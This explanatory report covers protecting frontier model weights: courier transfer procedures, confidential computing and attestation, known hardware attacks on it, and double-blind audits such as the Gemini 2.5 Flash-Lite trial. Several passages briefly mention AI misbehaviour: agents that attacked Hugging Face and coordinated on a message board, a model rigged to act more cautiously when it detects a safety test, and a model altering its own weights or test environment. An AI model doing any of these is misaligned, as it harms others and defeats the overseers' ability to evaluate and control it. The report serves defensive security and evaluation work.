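
This rule is manageable for moving a finished model but very restrictive for training one. When groups of machines train a model together, each group calculates gradients from its own share of the data, and the groups then combine their gradients to update the weights. Each weight has one gradient, so at 2 bytes each, the gradients for the trillion-parameter model also come to 2 terabytes. A single exchange through a 10-megabit-per-second cap would take 18.5 days. A training run has many steps, and machines in one building can exchange gradients after every one.

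Thiergart and colleagues offer one idea, which they call speculative. Several sites could train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and exchange gradients once a day on disks. A courier who delivers a 2-terabyte disk every 24 hours provides an average rate of

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 185 million bits a second

which is much faster than the capped network. The difficulty is that the sites would exchange gradients only 90 times in a 90-day run. Reinforcement learning may suit this better than other training, because the machines spend much of their time generating attempts and could perhaps do so for a day with slightly outdated weights. The draft gives no evidence that a large model would train well this way.

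The alternative, a fast encrypted link, would need a capacity of about 267 gigabits a second to carry the gradients once a minute. Gradients and weights are the same size, so a cap that allowed this much traffic would also let a thief send the weights out in a minute. The developer would have to rely on the encryption devices and on the security of the machines at both ends. Compressing the gradients would reduce the traffic, but a thief could compress the weights too.

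Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether such a link can be secure enough. They ask for evidence about it and for new ways to train with disks, and the *open questions* page of the June edition repeats the request. For now, a developer that wants to meet the draft's rules should probably plan to train each protected model in one building. It has to decide early, because building or converting a data centre takes years.

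### Carrying weights on a disk

The draft asks for "appropriate physical safeguards" when weights travel on a disk, but it does not list them. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Two people approve the delivery. A machine inside the enclave encrypts the weights with a new data key and writes them to the disk, together with a signed manifest. The readable weights never go onto the disk.
2. The key travels separately. If the sites share a secure link, the key holder can wait until the disk arrives and then send the key over the link, since 32 bytes fit under any cap. Otherwise, two couriers can each carry half of a split key, by different routes from the disk.
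3. The sender puts the disk in a tamper-evident bag and starts a custody record with the disk's serial number, the number on the seal and the root hash from the manifest. At every handover, both people sign the record and note the time.
4. The recipient compares the disk and the seal with the record, then connects the disk to an isolated machine. A disk has a small computer of its own that somebody could have altered, and the hashes of the files don't cover it.
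5. The isolated machine checks the signature and hashes and passes the encrypted files into the recipient's protected zone. Only then does the recipient get the key.
6. The recipient destroys the disk, and both sides record this. Flash disks have spare storage that ordinary overwriting can miss, so shredding is safer than wiping.

If the disk goes missing on the way, the developer destroys the key and sends another disk with a new one.

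The custody record shows who had the disk and when, but it can't prove that nobody copied the disk, because a skilled attacker may be able to replace the seal. A copy matters less if the key was kept elsewhere, but it is still a reason to protect the key for as long as the key exists. Destroying the disk, the final step, is also fairly ordinary practice, and Anthropic lists the secure destruction of storage media among its physical controls.

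The machine that writes the disk is the weakest point in this procedure. At 500 megabytes a second, a common speed for a portable drive, it can copy the whole model in 67 minutes, however low the network cap is. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude a thief who can plug in a USB drive, but a developer has to plan for one. It should allow disk writing on only one machine, keep that machine locked away and disable the ports on all the others. The machine should also write nothing until it has checked both approvals.

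### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was transferred to a closed network at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory announced on 28 August that it was running the model on its Venado supercomputer. Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Los Alamos shares the machine with researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories, and they use it for work that includes studying ageing plutonium and biological threats.

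Neither the laboratory's announcement nor a very similar one from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), which oversees the three laboratories, explains how the weights got there. Classified networks don't have ordinary internet connections, so a disk is a plausible guess. According to a story from April 2026, the weights arrived in a briefcase, but that account is second-hand and neither official announcement supports it. The announcements also don't show who held the key, whether a custody record existed or what happened to any disk afterwards.

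The closed network makes it much harder for an outside thief to send the weights anywhere, but it also limits what the developer can see and do. OpenAI can't switch the model off from its own offices if it has no connection to the network, and each new version needs another delivery. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security work that runs in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret data. Its Risk Report said in February 2026 that the company did not monitor how people used it there.

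Disk encryption would have protected o3 on the way to New Mexico, but not from a Venado administrator once the model was running there.

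## Running weights on a cloud provider's machines without letting it read them

A developer that rents hardware has the same problem as OpenAI at Los Alamos, since encryption in transit and at rest does not protect the weights while the model is running. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), concludes that running a model requires full access to its weights, prompts and answers. Mathematical methods can compute on encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for a large model.

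On an ordinary rented machine, the provider can read the weights through the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several customers.

A trusted execution environment is meant to keep the cloud provider from reading the weights while its machines run them. According to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the main processor fetches encrypted data from memory and decrypts them with a key specific to the program. The program works on the readable data, isolated from other software, and the processor encrypts the results before returning them to memory.

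### From a hardware key to readable weights

Suppose the provider offers a server with Intel processors and eight of NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the model's arithmetic. The developer has already delivered the encrypted weights and kept the key.

1. The chip makers have put a secret signing key inside each chip and certified the matching public key. This lets outsiders recognise a genuine chip.
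2. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never receives. During this measured start-up, the machine hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a running record:

   new record = hash(old record, hash of the next piece)

Changing any piece, or the order in which the pieces load, changes the final record. Software that loads later cannot restore the old one.
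3. The GPUs start in their own protected mode. The virtual machine checks a report signed with each GPU's key, and the two sides then encrypt the data they exchange.
4. A small loading program in the virtual machine creates a new key pair and requests an attestation report containing the final record, the new public key and a random number that the developer's key server has just sent. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report.
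5. The key server checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers, that the record matches the value the developer expects, that the firmware is recent, and that debugging, which would let an operator look inside, is off.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the 32-byte data key with the program's public key and sends it. The provider carries this message but cannot decrypt it.
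7. The program decrypts the weights inside protected memory, checks them against the manifest and passes them to the GPUs over the encrypted link.

According to NVIDIA, attestation usually happens once, at start-up, and does not delay individual answers.

The check in step 5 protects the weights only if the expected value comes from a trustworthy program. If the provider had built the loading program, it could have added an instruction to send the weights elsewhere, and the report would still match the expected value. The developer could do the same to steal customers' prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that every party be able to read the source code. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces the same file, so that each party can build the program separately and compare results. Publishing the program reveals little, because it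 contains no secrets and can load many different models.

The parties also have to examine the libraries that the program includes. Attestation would not have stopped the malicious LiteLLM code if a developer had approved a program containing it, because the record would have matched the approved program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty system and adding only what the program needs.

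### Where the key server should be

The developer can put its key server in any of three places. The easiest is the cloud provider's own key service, which can often check attestation reports without extra work. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the rules to give themselves permission to decrypt. The provider, which this arrangement is supposed to keep out, also runs the key service and could in principle bypass the rules.

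The developer can instead run a key server on its own machines or with another company. A change to the provider's rules then has no effect, but the developer has to protect the keys itself and write software that checks attestation reports. A mistake in that software could release the key to a fake machine.

The key server can also run inside a trusted execution environment, so that the key never exists outside protected memory. RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively call for this, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. This setup is harder to build, partly because some of these environments have no permanent storage and lose the key when they restart.

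For most developers, a separate key server outside the provider's control is probably the best choice currently. The server can stay disconnected except when a machine needs to load the model. If machines restart only every few weeks, an attacker has few chances to request the key.

The developer has to remove each version of the loading program from the approved list as soon as it retires that version, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the developer finds a serious flaw in version 3 and moves to version 4, but leaves version 3's record on the list. The provider, or someone who has broken into its systems, can start version 3 again, obtain the key because that version is still approved, and then exploit the flaw.

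### What each party can still do

The first three rows below follow NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which lists what seven parties control and what the system should keep from them. That list omits the chip maker, so the last row draws on risks that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

| Party | What it controls | What the system should keep from it | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Servers, firmware updates, network and storage | Readable weights, their keys and the contents of protected memory | Turn off the machine, cut its network or attack the hardware |
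| Developer | Weights, loading program and rules for releasing the key | Customers' stored data and operating logs | Supply a program that leaks customers' prompts |
| Key-server administrator | Expected values and the key server's settings | Control of the provider's machines | Approve the wrong program and release the key |
| Chip maker | Chip design, firmware and certificates | Nothing in this design limits it | Certify a fake chip or ship a flaw, deliberately or not |

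The developer therefore still relies on chip makers: NVIDIA to protect the GPUs, and Intel or AMD to protect the main processor. This is easier to accept than relying on the provider alone, because the chip makers do not normally run the data centre. A thief would need help from both the provider and a chip maker, or a flaw in the chips.

A key-server administrator who can change the expected values can release the key without breaking any hardware protections, so these changes need two-person approval, as the transfer did.

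NVIDIA also excludes flaws in the software that runs the model. If a customer's request exploits a bug to take over that software, the attacker gains access to the protected memory that holds the weights. The outbound cap and the firewall rules are therefore still useful.

The protection works in both directions, so it is also the basis of double-blind evaluation, in which the developer cannot read the auditor's prompts.

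### What it costs in speed

A developer that serves millions of people will not accept a large slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested seven main models with protection on and off, using the same server, disks and eight Blackwell B200 GPUs each time.

| Workload | Slowdown | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on one GPU, ordinary software | 34–39% | The GPU waits while each new token is copied out |
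| Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU, modified software | Under 1% in most tests | Little remains |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs | 1.5% | Encrypted traffic between GPUs |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs | About 3% | More encrypted traffic between GPUs |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, short answers | 14% | The GPUs exchange a lot of data while reading the prompt |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% | Encrypted traffic between GPUs |

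Protection barely affects the arithmetic inside a GPU. The delay comes from communication, starting with the commands that the main processor sends. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. A model with 9 billion parameters needed about 185 commands for each step in writing its answers, which adds

185 × 12 = 2,220 microseconds

or about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that had taken 4.51. Software can avoid most of this by recording a whole sequence of commands once and starting it with a single command. In a synthetic test, protection made a step 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the commands one by one, and only 4% longer when it sent them as one recording.

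The 34–39% slowdown has a related cause. Software normally copies each new token out of the GPU while the GPU works on the next one, but with protection on, the copy holds up everything else. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, and the delay almost disappeared. The "under 1%" result is for a much larger model than the 34–39% result, so comparing the two rows overstates the effect of this change. But in another single-GPU test, the change cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed.

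Software cannot remove the slowdown caused by encrypting traffic between GPUs. The best way to reduce it is to spread a model over no more GPUs than it needs. With MiniMax-M2.7, a model of 229 billion parameters, four GPUs produced 94% as much text as eight. Longer answers also help, because the GPUs process the prompt only once. Lengthening answers from 256 to 2,048 tokens cut the slowdown from 14% to about 1%, although single runs can be off by about 2 percentage points.

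To serve the same number of users, a developer has to rent extra machines:

extra machines = 1 ÷ (1 − slowdown) − 1

Making up for a 3% slowdown takes about 3% more machines, but making up for a 39% slowdown takes 64% more. A developer that tried the protection with unmodified software could easily conclude that it was unaffordable.

Earlier figures are for the H100, a GPU from the generation before Blackwell. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) tested it, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports slowdowns of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. This fits the explanation above, since a fixed delay matters less when each step takes longer. *CloakLM* puts the general overhead higher, at about 10–20%. According to the vendor Super Protocol (2026), the H100's protected mode for several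 GPUs left the traffic between them unencrypted, so its results are a poor guide to the overhead of protecting a model that needs eight GPUs.

The Blackwell results are encouraging, but both authors work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low numbers. They did not test whether the protection can withstand an attack. They also did not test a model as large as the running example. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight of them hold

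8 × 183 = 1,464 gigabytes

which is too little for 2 terabytes of weights. The developer could store each number in one byte, halving the file, or use two servers. But protection blocks the fast direct path between a GPU's memory and the network, and traffic between servers has to take a slower route through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure that route, so nobody should assume a 3% slowdown for a model spread over two servers.

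Loading the weights is less of a worry. In different tests, the encrypted path into each GPU carried between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes a second, compared with 51.6 without protection. If the developer halves the file's size and all eight GPUs load at once, each receives 125 gigabytes. This takes between 13 and 36 seconds, instead of about 2.5.

### Weak points in the hardware

NVIDIA's protected mode controls who can read a GPU's memory but does not encrypt that memory. *CloakLM* explains that a GPU reads the weights so often that encrypting them in memory would slow it too much. Someone who managed to probe the memory directly could recover the weights even with the protection on.

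Thiergart and colleagues find other gaps between commercial chips and what SL5 would need. A Blackwell GPU relies on the main processor's trusted execution environment to isolate its memory and verify its code. If that environment fails, the GPU cannot keep the host out on its own. In their draft, they call for GPUs that can block the host's access whatever software the host runs, and that resist tampering with the cores and memory where the weights are readable. They also warn that an attacker might steal data by combining several operations that are each permitted. One research design, Ascend-CC, does not require the main processor to be trusted and checks the sequence of operations. But new hardware features take years to develop, so an AI developer that wants them has to approach chip makers early.

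The draft's other objection is that chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Researchers have since shown that these attacks can be cheap.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reported that the attack extracted secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker could also pass NVIDIA's checks while running an AI program with no protection. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, whereas Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* puts this device at $1,000. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

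*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) followed in September 2026 with a smaller device that someone can install in minutes. The device makes the processor read old encrypted data as if they were current, which works because Intel's and AMD's protections keep memory secret but do not check that it is up to date. On Intel machines, an attacker could take control of a protected virtual machine and forge attestation reports, while the effects on AMD machines were more limited. The attacker needs control of the server's software as well as brief physical access. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the device costs under $200 and that a simple software patch is not feasible. Intel and AMD accepted the findings but replied that physical attacks are outside what their products protect against.

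That reply is reasonable for a customer worried about remote hackers, but it is much less useful to a developer worried about its cloud provider, because the provider has physical access to the servers.

Other attacks need no physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which lets a malicious host read and change the protected memory of AMD machines and forge their reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). Chip makers do promise to stop a malicious host, and AMD released firmware updates. In September, *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on AMD machines with similar results.

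The developer's key server should therefore refuse machines without the latest security updates. However, on the day a patch comes out, the developer may have to stop loading its model on most of the provider's machines until the provider has updated them.

Researchers have also found ways to get information without reading the protected memory itself. Unmitigated Risk describes TDXRay, an attack that reconstructed users' prompts word for word by watching how a program on an Intel machine used the processor's shared cache. The attack recovered prompts, which are far smaller than model weights. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's protection, found that it secures bulk data but not always the information around that data. NVIDIA's secret components also make the system hard for outsiders to examine, according to the study.

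Even when the chips work properly, attestation shows what software a genuine chip is running but not where the chip is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a connection protected by attestation from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

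This makes stolen attestation keys more dangerous for a developer. If the developer's key server accepts any genuine Intel chip, an attacker could buy a server, take as long as needed to extract the chip's attestation key, and sign a false report with it. The attacker would still need the encrypted weights and a way to reach the key server. The developer can make this attack harder by accepting only chips on a list of the provider's machines, though that does not help if the provider is the attacker.

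CloakLM partly protects weights that are readable in GPU memory by scattering them, so that someone who copies the raw memory gets fragments in an unknown order. It is meant only to make theft harder. It assumes that the system running the model, including its hypervisor, is trustworthy, so it would not stop a cloud administrator who controls the hypervisor. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted want something stronger, and ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth in importance.

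Trusted execution environments are still useful. Without one, a single administrator with the right login may be able to copy the weights remotely. If the environment is fully patched, a thief probably needs a new flaw or a person in the data centre. An attack like DDRop requires control of the software as well as physical access, and a provider can make that combination rare by giving no employee both.

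### Relying on the provider instead

Most models run without this protection because it slows them down, according to *CloakLM*. Their developers rely instead on contracts, staff vetting, separate accounts and the limits cloud providers put on their own employees.

AWS has described such limits most fully. It designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its rented machines, to give AWS operators no access to customers' data, and it repeats this guarantee in its service terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the system as an example but note that such claims are hard for outsiders to verify. The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. The review is better evidence than a promise, but it covers only the 2023 design, and its conclusions hold only if AWS builds and runs the system as described.

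Google and Microsoft sell confidential virtual machines, and AWS sells its own form of isolated computing. A provider that sells these products does not necessarily use them when it runs another company's model. On a managed service such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft's Azure AI, the provider also runs the software that passes prompts to the model, so its staff have more legitimate reasons to work on those systems than if it only rented out the machines.

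Even if a cloud provider's operators cannot read a machine's memory, they may still control the machine through administrative tools that can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's service, including its security rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that providers also restrict staff access to these tools.

Unlike hardware, a contract covers physical attacks. If a provider's technician installs a device like DDRop, the developer can sue, and the technician may go to prison. But the developer has to find out first, and by then the thief may already have the weights. Using separate accounts, for example one for the encrypted weights and another for the keys, limits what someone with a stolen login can reach, but not what a provider that controls both accounts can reach.

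A developer can combine the two approaches at fairly low cost. The hardware makes it harder to steal the weights through software, and guards, cameras and background checks make it harder to tamper with the machines. The combination would still not achieve SL5, but it would probably stop many attackers who can now succeed with a single stolen administrator login.

### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners

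In November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude, a critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. The policy promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams" for models under its AI Safety Level 3 standard. The critic pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are large companies with a motive to steal a competitor's weights, and that Claude runs in many of their ordinary data centres.

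The critic argued that if a senior executive at one of the three companies ordered the theft, a team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and could alter the access records or redirect a new copy of the model to another machine. The critic believed a competent team could then extract the weights, and took the recommendations in Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference as a sign that current data centres fell short. The critic still thought an attempt unlikely, and put the chance that any of the companies would consider it worth the risk within a year at roughly 6%.

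Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applies its Level 3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including on cloud providers' machines, and has made no exceptions. He would not discuss individual partners. Another Anthropic employee said the critic's scenario was outside the policy because a May 2025 change had excluded "sophisticated" insiders. He also doubted that the cloud providers had teams for stealing from their partners.

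Much of the argument then concerned the meaning of "insider", because the policy excludes insiders with access to "systems that process model weights". The critic said most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees. The critic estimated that extending the term to the cloud companies could increase the number of excluded people from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000.

The second Anthropic employee replied that he had understood the exclusion to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and did not think thousands of people at the partners had such access. On his reading, the policy still promises to stop a technician who can touch the machines but has no authorisation. He believed Anthropic was well protected against such people, but said he did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners. He also said he would argue for clearer wording.

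The critic's argument about the wording is stronger. A technician who can open a server has access to a system that processes weights, even if that person isn't authorised to see them. The staff member's reading gives more protection than the text does, so Anthropic would lose little by writing it into the policy.

It is harder to say who is right about the actual security. Another participant defended the cloud companies by citing AWS's Nitro System and arguing that standing next to a server does not give someone access to its data. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. DDRop has since strengthened that reply by defeating protections that many ordinary servers do not use. But DDRop tested Intel's and AMD's protections, not Nitro, and its attack required control of the server's software as well as its hardware.

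The critic's scenario also requires executives to risk prison and the loss of their largest cloud customers. Those risks are a fairly strong deterrent today, but they would deter less if a stolen model became valuable enough. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism without naming any partner by stating whether its partners' machines must pass attestation before receiving a key, and whether Anthropic alone controls the server that releases the key.

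## Letting an auditor test weights it never receives

The hardware that stops a cloud provider from reading weights can also help a developer and an auditor protect their secrets from each other. The developer wants the auditor to test the model without getting a copy of it, and the auditor wants to keep its prompts from the developer, who could otherwise train on them.

An auditor that uses the developer's ordinary interface reveals its prompts to the developer. The developer can promise not to store them, but a promise does not prevent accidents, and test questions seem to reach training data fairly often. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), research has found strong evidence of leaked questions in roughly half of 31 language models, and has also found that leaked questions raise scores more in larger models.

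If the developer handed over the weights instead, the auditor could run its tests without sharing its prompts. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received readable frontier weights for this purpose. NIST, the US standards agency, offers a separate test environment where researchers can submit models for testing on hidden data, starting with three image-analysis tasks. This protects the test data but does little for a company that does not want to send its model elsewhere. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need privacy and that existing methods protect the evaluator's privacy particularly poorly.

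### A guarded room

The older solution is to bring the auditor to a secure room where they can work with the whole model. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish recommend the kind of room that intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry use for sensitive papers. Visitors hand in their phones and belongings at the door. The walls block sound and radio signals, guards stand outside, and staff regularly search the room for hidden devices.

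The room protects the weights because they are so large. Someone copying the 2-terabyte model from a screen by hand at 4 bytes a second, roughly a typist's speed, would need about 16,000 years. The room protects a training method less well, because an auditor can remember it.

Volkov and colleagues also describe a cheaper version, a laptop with no USB, printer or video connections that can only log in to the developer's research system. The developer can lock the laptop remotely if the auditor behaves oddly. But the auditor can take it home, where nobody stops them from photographing the screen.

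Somebody has to build and maintain a secure room, and auditors have to travel to it and work without their usual tools. Volkov and colleagues believe that rooms in universities and cities with many AI companies could easily be worth the money, but they give no cost estimate. They also do not know whether working there would reduce an auditor's output by 20% or by a factor of 10. They wrote their opinion piece to start a discussion, partly in response to the 2024 Mistral leak, which reportedly came from an employee of a business partner that had received the full model. Giving an auditor the full model creates much the same risk.

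A guarded room protects the auditor's secrets much less than the developer's, since the developer owns the computers and can record what the auditor types. The developer also has a say in what visitors may investigate, and better locks or encryption would not change that. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the scope they had agreed with OpenAI left out how the behaviour arose in training.

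### How a double-blind evaluation runs

In a double-blind evaluation, the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the prompts. They put the weights and prompts into a trusted execution environment and take out only the results they have agreed to release.

Cryptographers have long explained the idea with a story about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes everything. They run it on a protected machine and use attestation to check that the machine is running only that program before they type in their balances.

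An audit is more complicated, because both sides bring code as well as data. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, develops PySyft, a program that manages the exchange. Suppose an auditor wants to run 10,000 secret prompts on the trillion-parameter model:

1. **Mock interface.** The developer supplies a fake model that accepts the same kind of input as the real one and returns made-up answers in the same format. The auditor uses it to write and debug the test program. The parties can skip this if the model has a standard interface, or do it after the launch.
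2. **Launch.** One party rents the shared machine and starts it. This party can switch the machine off but gets no other privilege.
3. **Verification.** Each party separately requests an attestation report and compares the software hashes in it with the values it expects. It can get those values by building the software from source, or rely on somebody else who has.
4. **Upload.** The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the code that runs them. The auditor sends in the encrypted prompts and the test code.
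5. **Approval.** Each party reads the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out, and approves or rejects it. Neither can start the run alone.
6. **Run.** The machine puts the prompts to the model and collects the answers.
7. **Release.** The results go to one party or both, as they decided when they submitted the code.
8. **Shutdown.** The machine deletes what it holds and stops. The key that encrypted its memory disappears with it.

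The order of steps 4 and 5 affects security. In this version, while the parties read each other's code, the real weights and prompts are already in the machine, where a bug in the approval software could expose them. In OpenMined's 2024 pilot, the files entered only after both sides had approved the run, which seems safer.

The machine should also withhold error messages and memory dumps from the developer. Engineers normally want both when a program crashes, but either can easily contain the prompt that caused the crash.

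### Approving code that nobody may read

In the millionaires' problem, where two people find out who is richer without revealing their wealth, both can read the whole program before they use it. In an audit, the developer will not show the auditor all the code that runs its model, since that would reveal the model's design. The auditor may also want to hide how it grades answers. If it does, each side has to approve code it cannot read.

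Trask and colleagues solve this by breaking the code into very small operations. Even when a model's design is secret, the code that runs it consists largely of calls to functions in public software libraries, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. Anyone can read the source of that function and see that it does not contact a network. The parties draw up an allow-list of such functions. When a party submits its code, a tool called syft-restrict checks that every blacked-out part uses only functions on the list.

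The tool accepts the developer's hidden code if it adds and multiplies tables, but rejects it if it also starts a network server. When the tool accepts the code, the auditor learns that the code cannot send the prompts out, without learning what it calculates.

The list has to be drawn up carefully because a seemingly harmless function that opens saved files could open a pickle file containing malicious code. Code without network access can also send signals by varying its running time or its load on the chip, and the machine's operator may be able to measure both. Trask and colleagues' scheme does not address such signals.

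An allow-list also does not show whether the developer is honest. The hidden code could contain a rule that makes the model more cautious whenever a prompt resembles a safety test. Such a rule needs only numerical comparisons, which every allow-list has to permit. The test result would then be worthless, even though the prompts stayed secret.

The software around the hidden code needs checking too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in a system Meta uses to process private messages on protected AMD and NVIDIA hardware. Eight were serious enough that an attacker could have bypassed the privacy guarantees. Attestation does not reveal flaws like these in approved code.

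### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined first tried the procedure between two organisations in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows from the biology dataset CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's confidential questions. The shared machine had an NVIDIA H100 and ran on Microsoft's cloud.

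Everyone joined one call, and they took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the evaluation and run it. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, on review and approval, even though the test had only five rows and contained nothing confidential.

The pilot showed that the software worked from end to end but could not show whether a company would trust it with a real model. The researcher could also see GPT-2's entire architecture, whereas the developer of a closed model would want to hide its architecture. The pilot predated the allow-list method.

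### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model, on a rented Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU.

The prompts came from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the industry group MLCommons. The organisers took them from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI, an auditing institute, encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and graded the answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own secret prompts, written to draw out content that would be specifically harmful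 in Singapore.

AVERI gave Google a confidential report containing a short assessment and a few numbers. Neither party published a safety score, so outsiders know the test took place but not how the model performed. AVERI took no payment, according to MINT Research. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

Google overstates the model's standing by calling it "frontier class". At its release in 2025, Google described it as the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 models. It ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so its weights are probably at most a twenty-fifth of the size of those in the running example. A larger model would need several protected GPUs, perhaps in several servers, and Trask and colleagues name that as their next step.

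The reported slowdown from the protection is under 5%, and the account of the 2024 pilot gives a similar figure. Both figures come from NVIDIA's 2023 tests of the H100, and no separate measurement with the protection on and off is reported for either. Even a 50% slowdown would hardly matter for a few thousand prompts.

The main obstacle was again human work, which Trask and colleagues identify as legal agreements and code review. They hope that checking a protected machine will one day be as simple as looking for the padlock in a web browser. This could soon matter more because, from January 2028, an Illinois law will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to pay for independent audits of their compliance. The law does not require double-blind tests, but an auditor who wants to run one every year will not want to negotiate the terms from scratch each time.

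### Google's three roles

Normally, a cloud provider could defeat a trusted execution environment only with the chip maker's help or by finding a flaw in the hardware or software. In this trial, Google might have managed it alone. Trask and colleagues disclose the reasons:

- Some of the code that ran Gemini stayed closed. Rewriting it with open libraries was too much work for the project, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or check all of it against the allow-list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
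- Nobody outside Google could reproduce the operating system. Its source code is public, and outsiders have validated the way Google builds it, but each build uses private signing keys. An outsider who builds it from the same source gets a different hash.
- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report.

Google owned the model, operated the cloud and vouched for the machine. It could have obtained the prompts by hiding a function in the closed code to copy them, altering the operating system, or signing a report for a machine with no protection. There is no sign that it did any of this.

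The security company CENSUS examined Google Cloud machines of the same type, with Intel processors and H100 GPUs, and found that the basic attestation and isolation worked as intended, though it also found weaknesses that need fixing. But working hardware does not help much if its owner can choose which software it attests to.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports only the weaker claim that Google would have had to cheat deliberately to see them. The trial still made accidental exposure much less likely than it is with an ordinary interface, where an auditor's prompts can end up in a log and then in a training dataset without anyone intending it.

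The trial also showed that the lawyers and security staff of several organisations could agree to put a commercial model and a real secret test on the same machine, which had been uncertain. But all the evidence comes from participants. The technical report has 30 authors, all from the organisations involved, and half list Google as an employer.

AVERI also had no way to tell from the attestation whether the weights it tested were the ones that Google's customers use.

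In the 2024 pilot, Microsoft operated the machine, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation, so the organisation standing in as model owner did neither. The next trial could fairly easily keep this division of work but use real secrets. It would probably also need an open version of the code that runs the model, which is harder.

Trask and colleagues speculate that the same method could help with tests of very capable models. They suggest that if such a model tried to alter its own weights or test environment, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. This would require repeated checks while the model runs, because a single check at start-up would miss any later change.

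### Tying the audit to the model on sale

After a double-blind evaluation, customers still have to trust that the model they are using is the one that passed. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check this.

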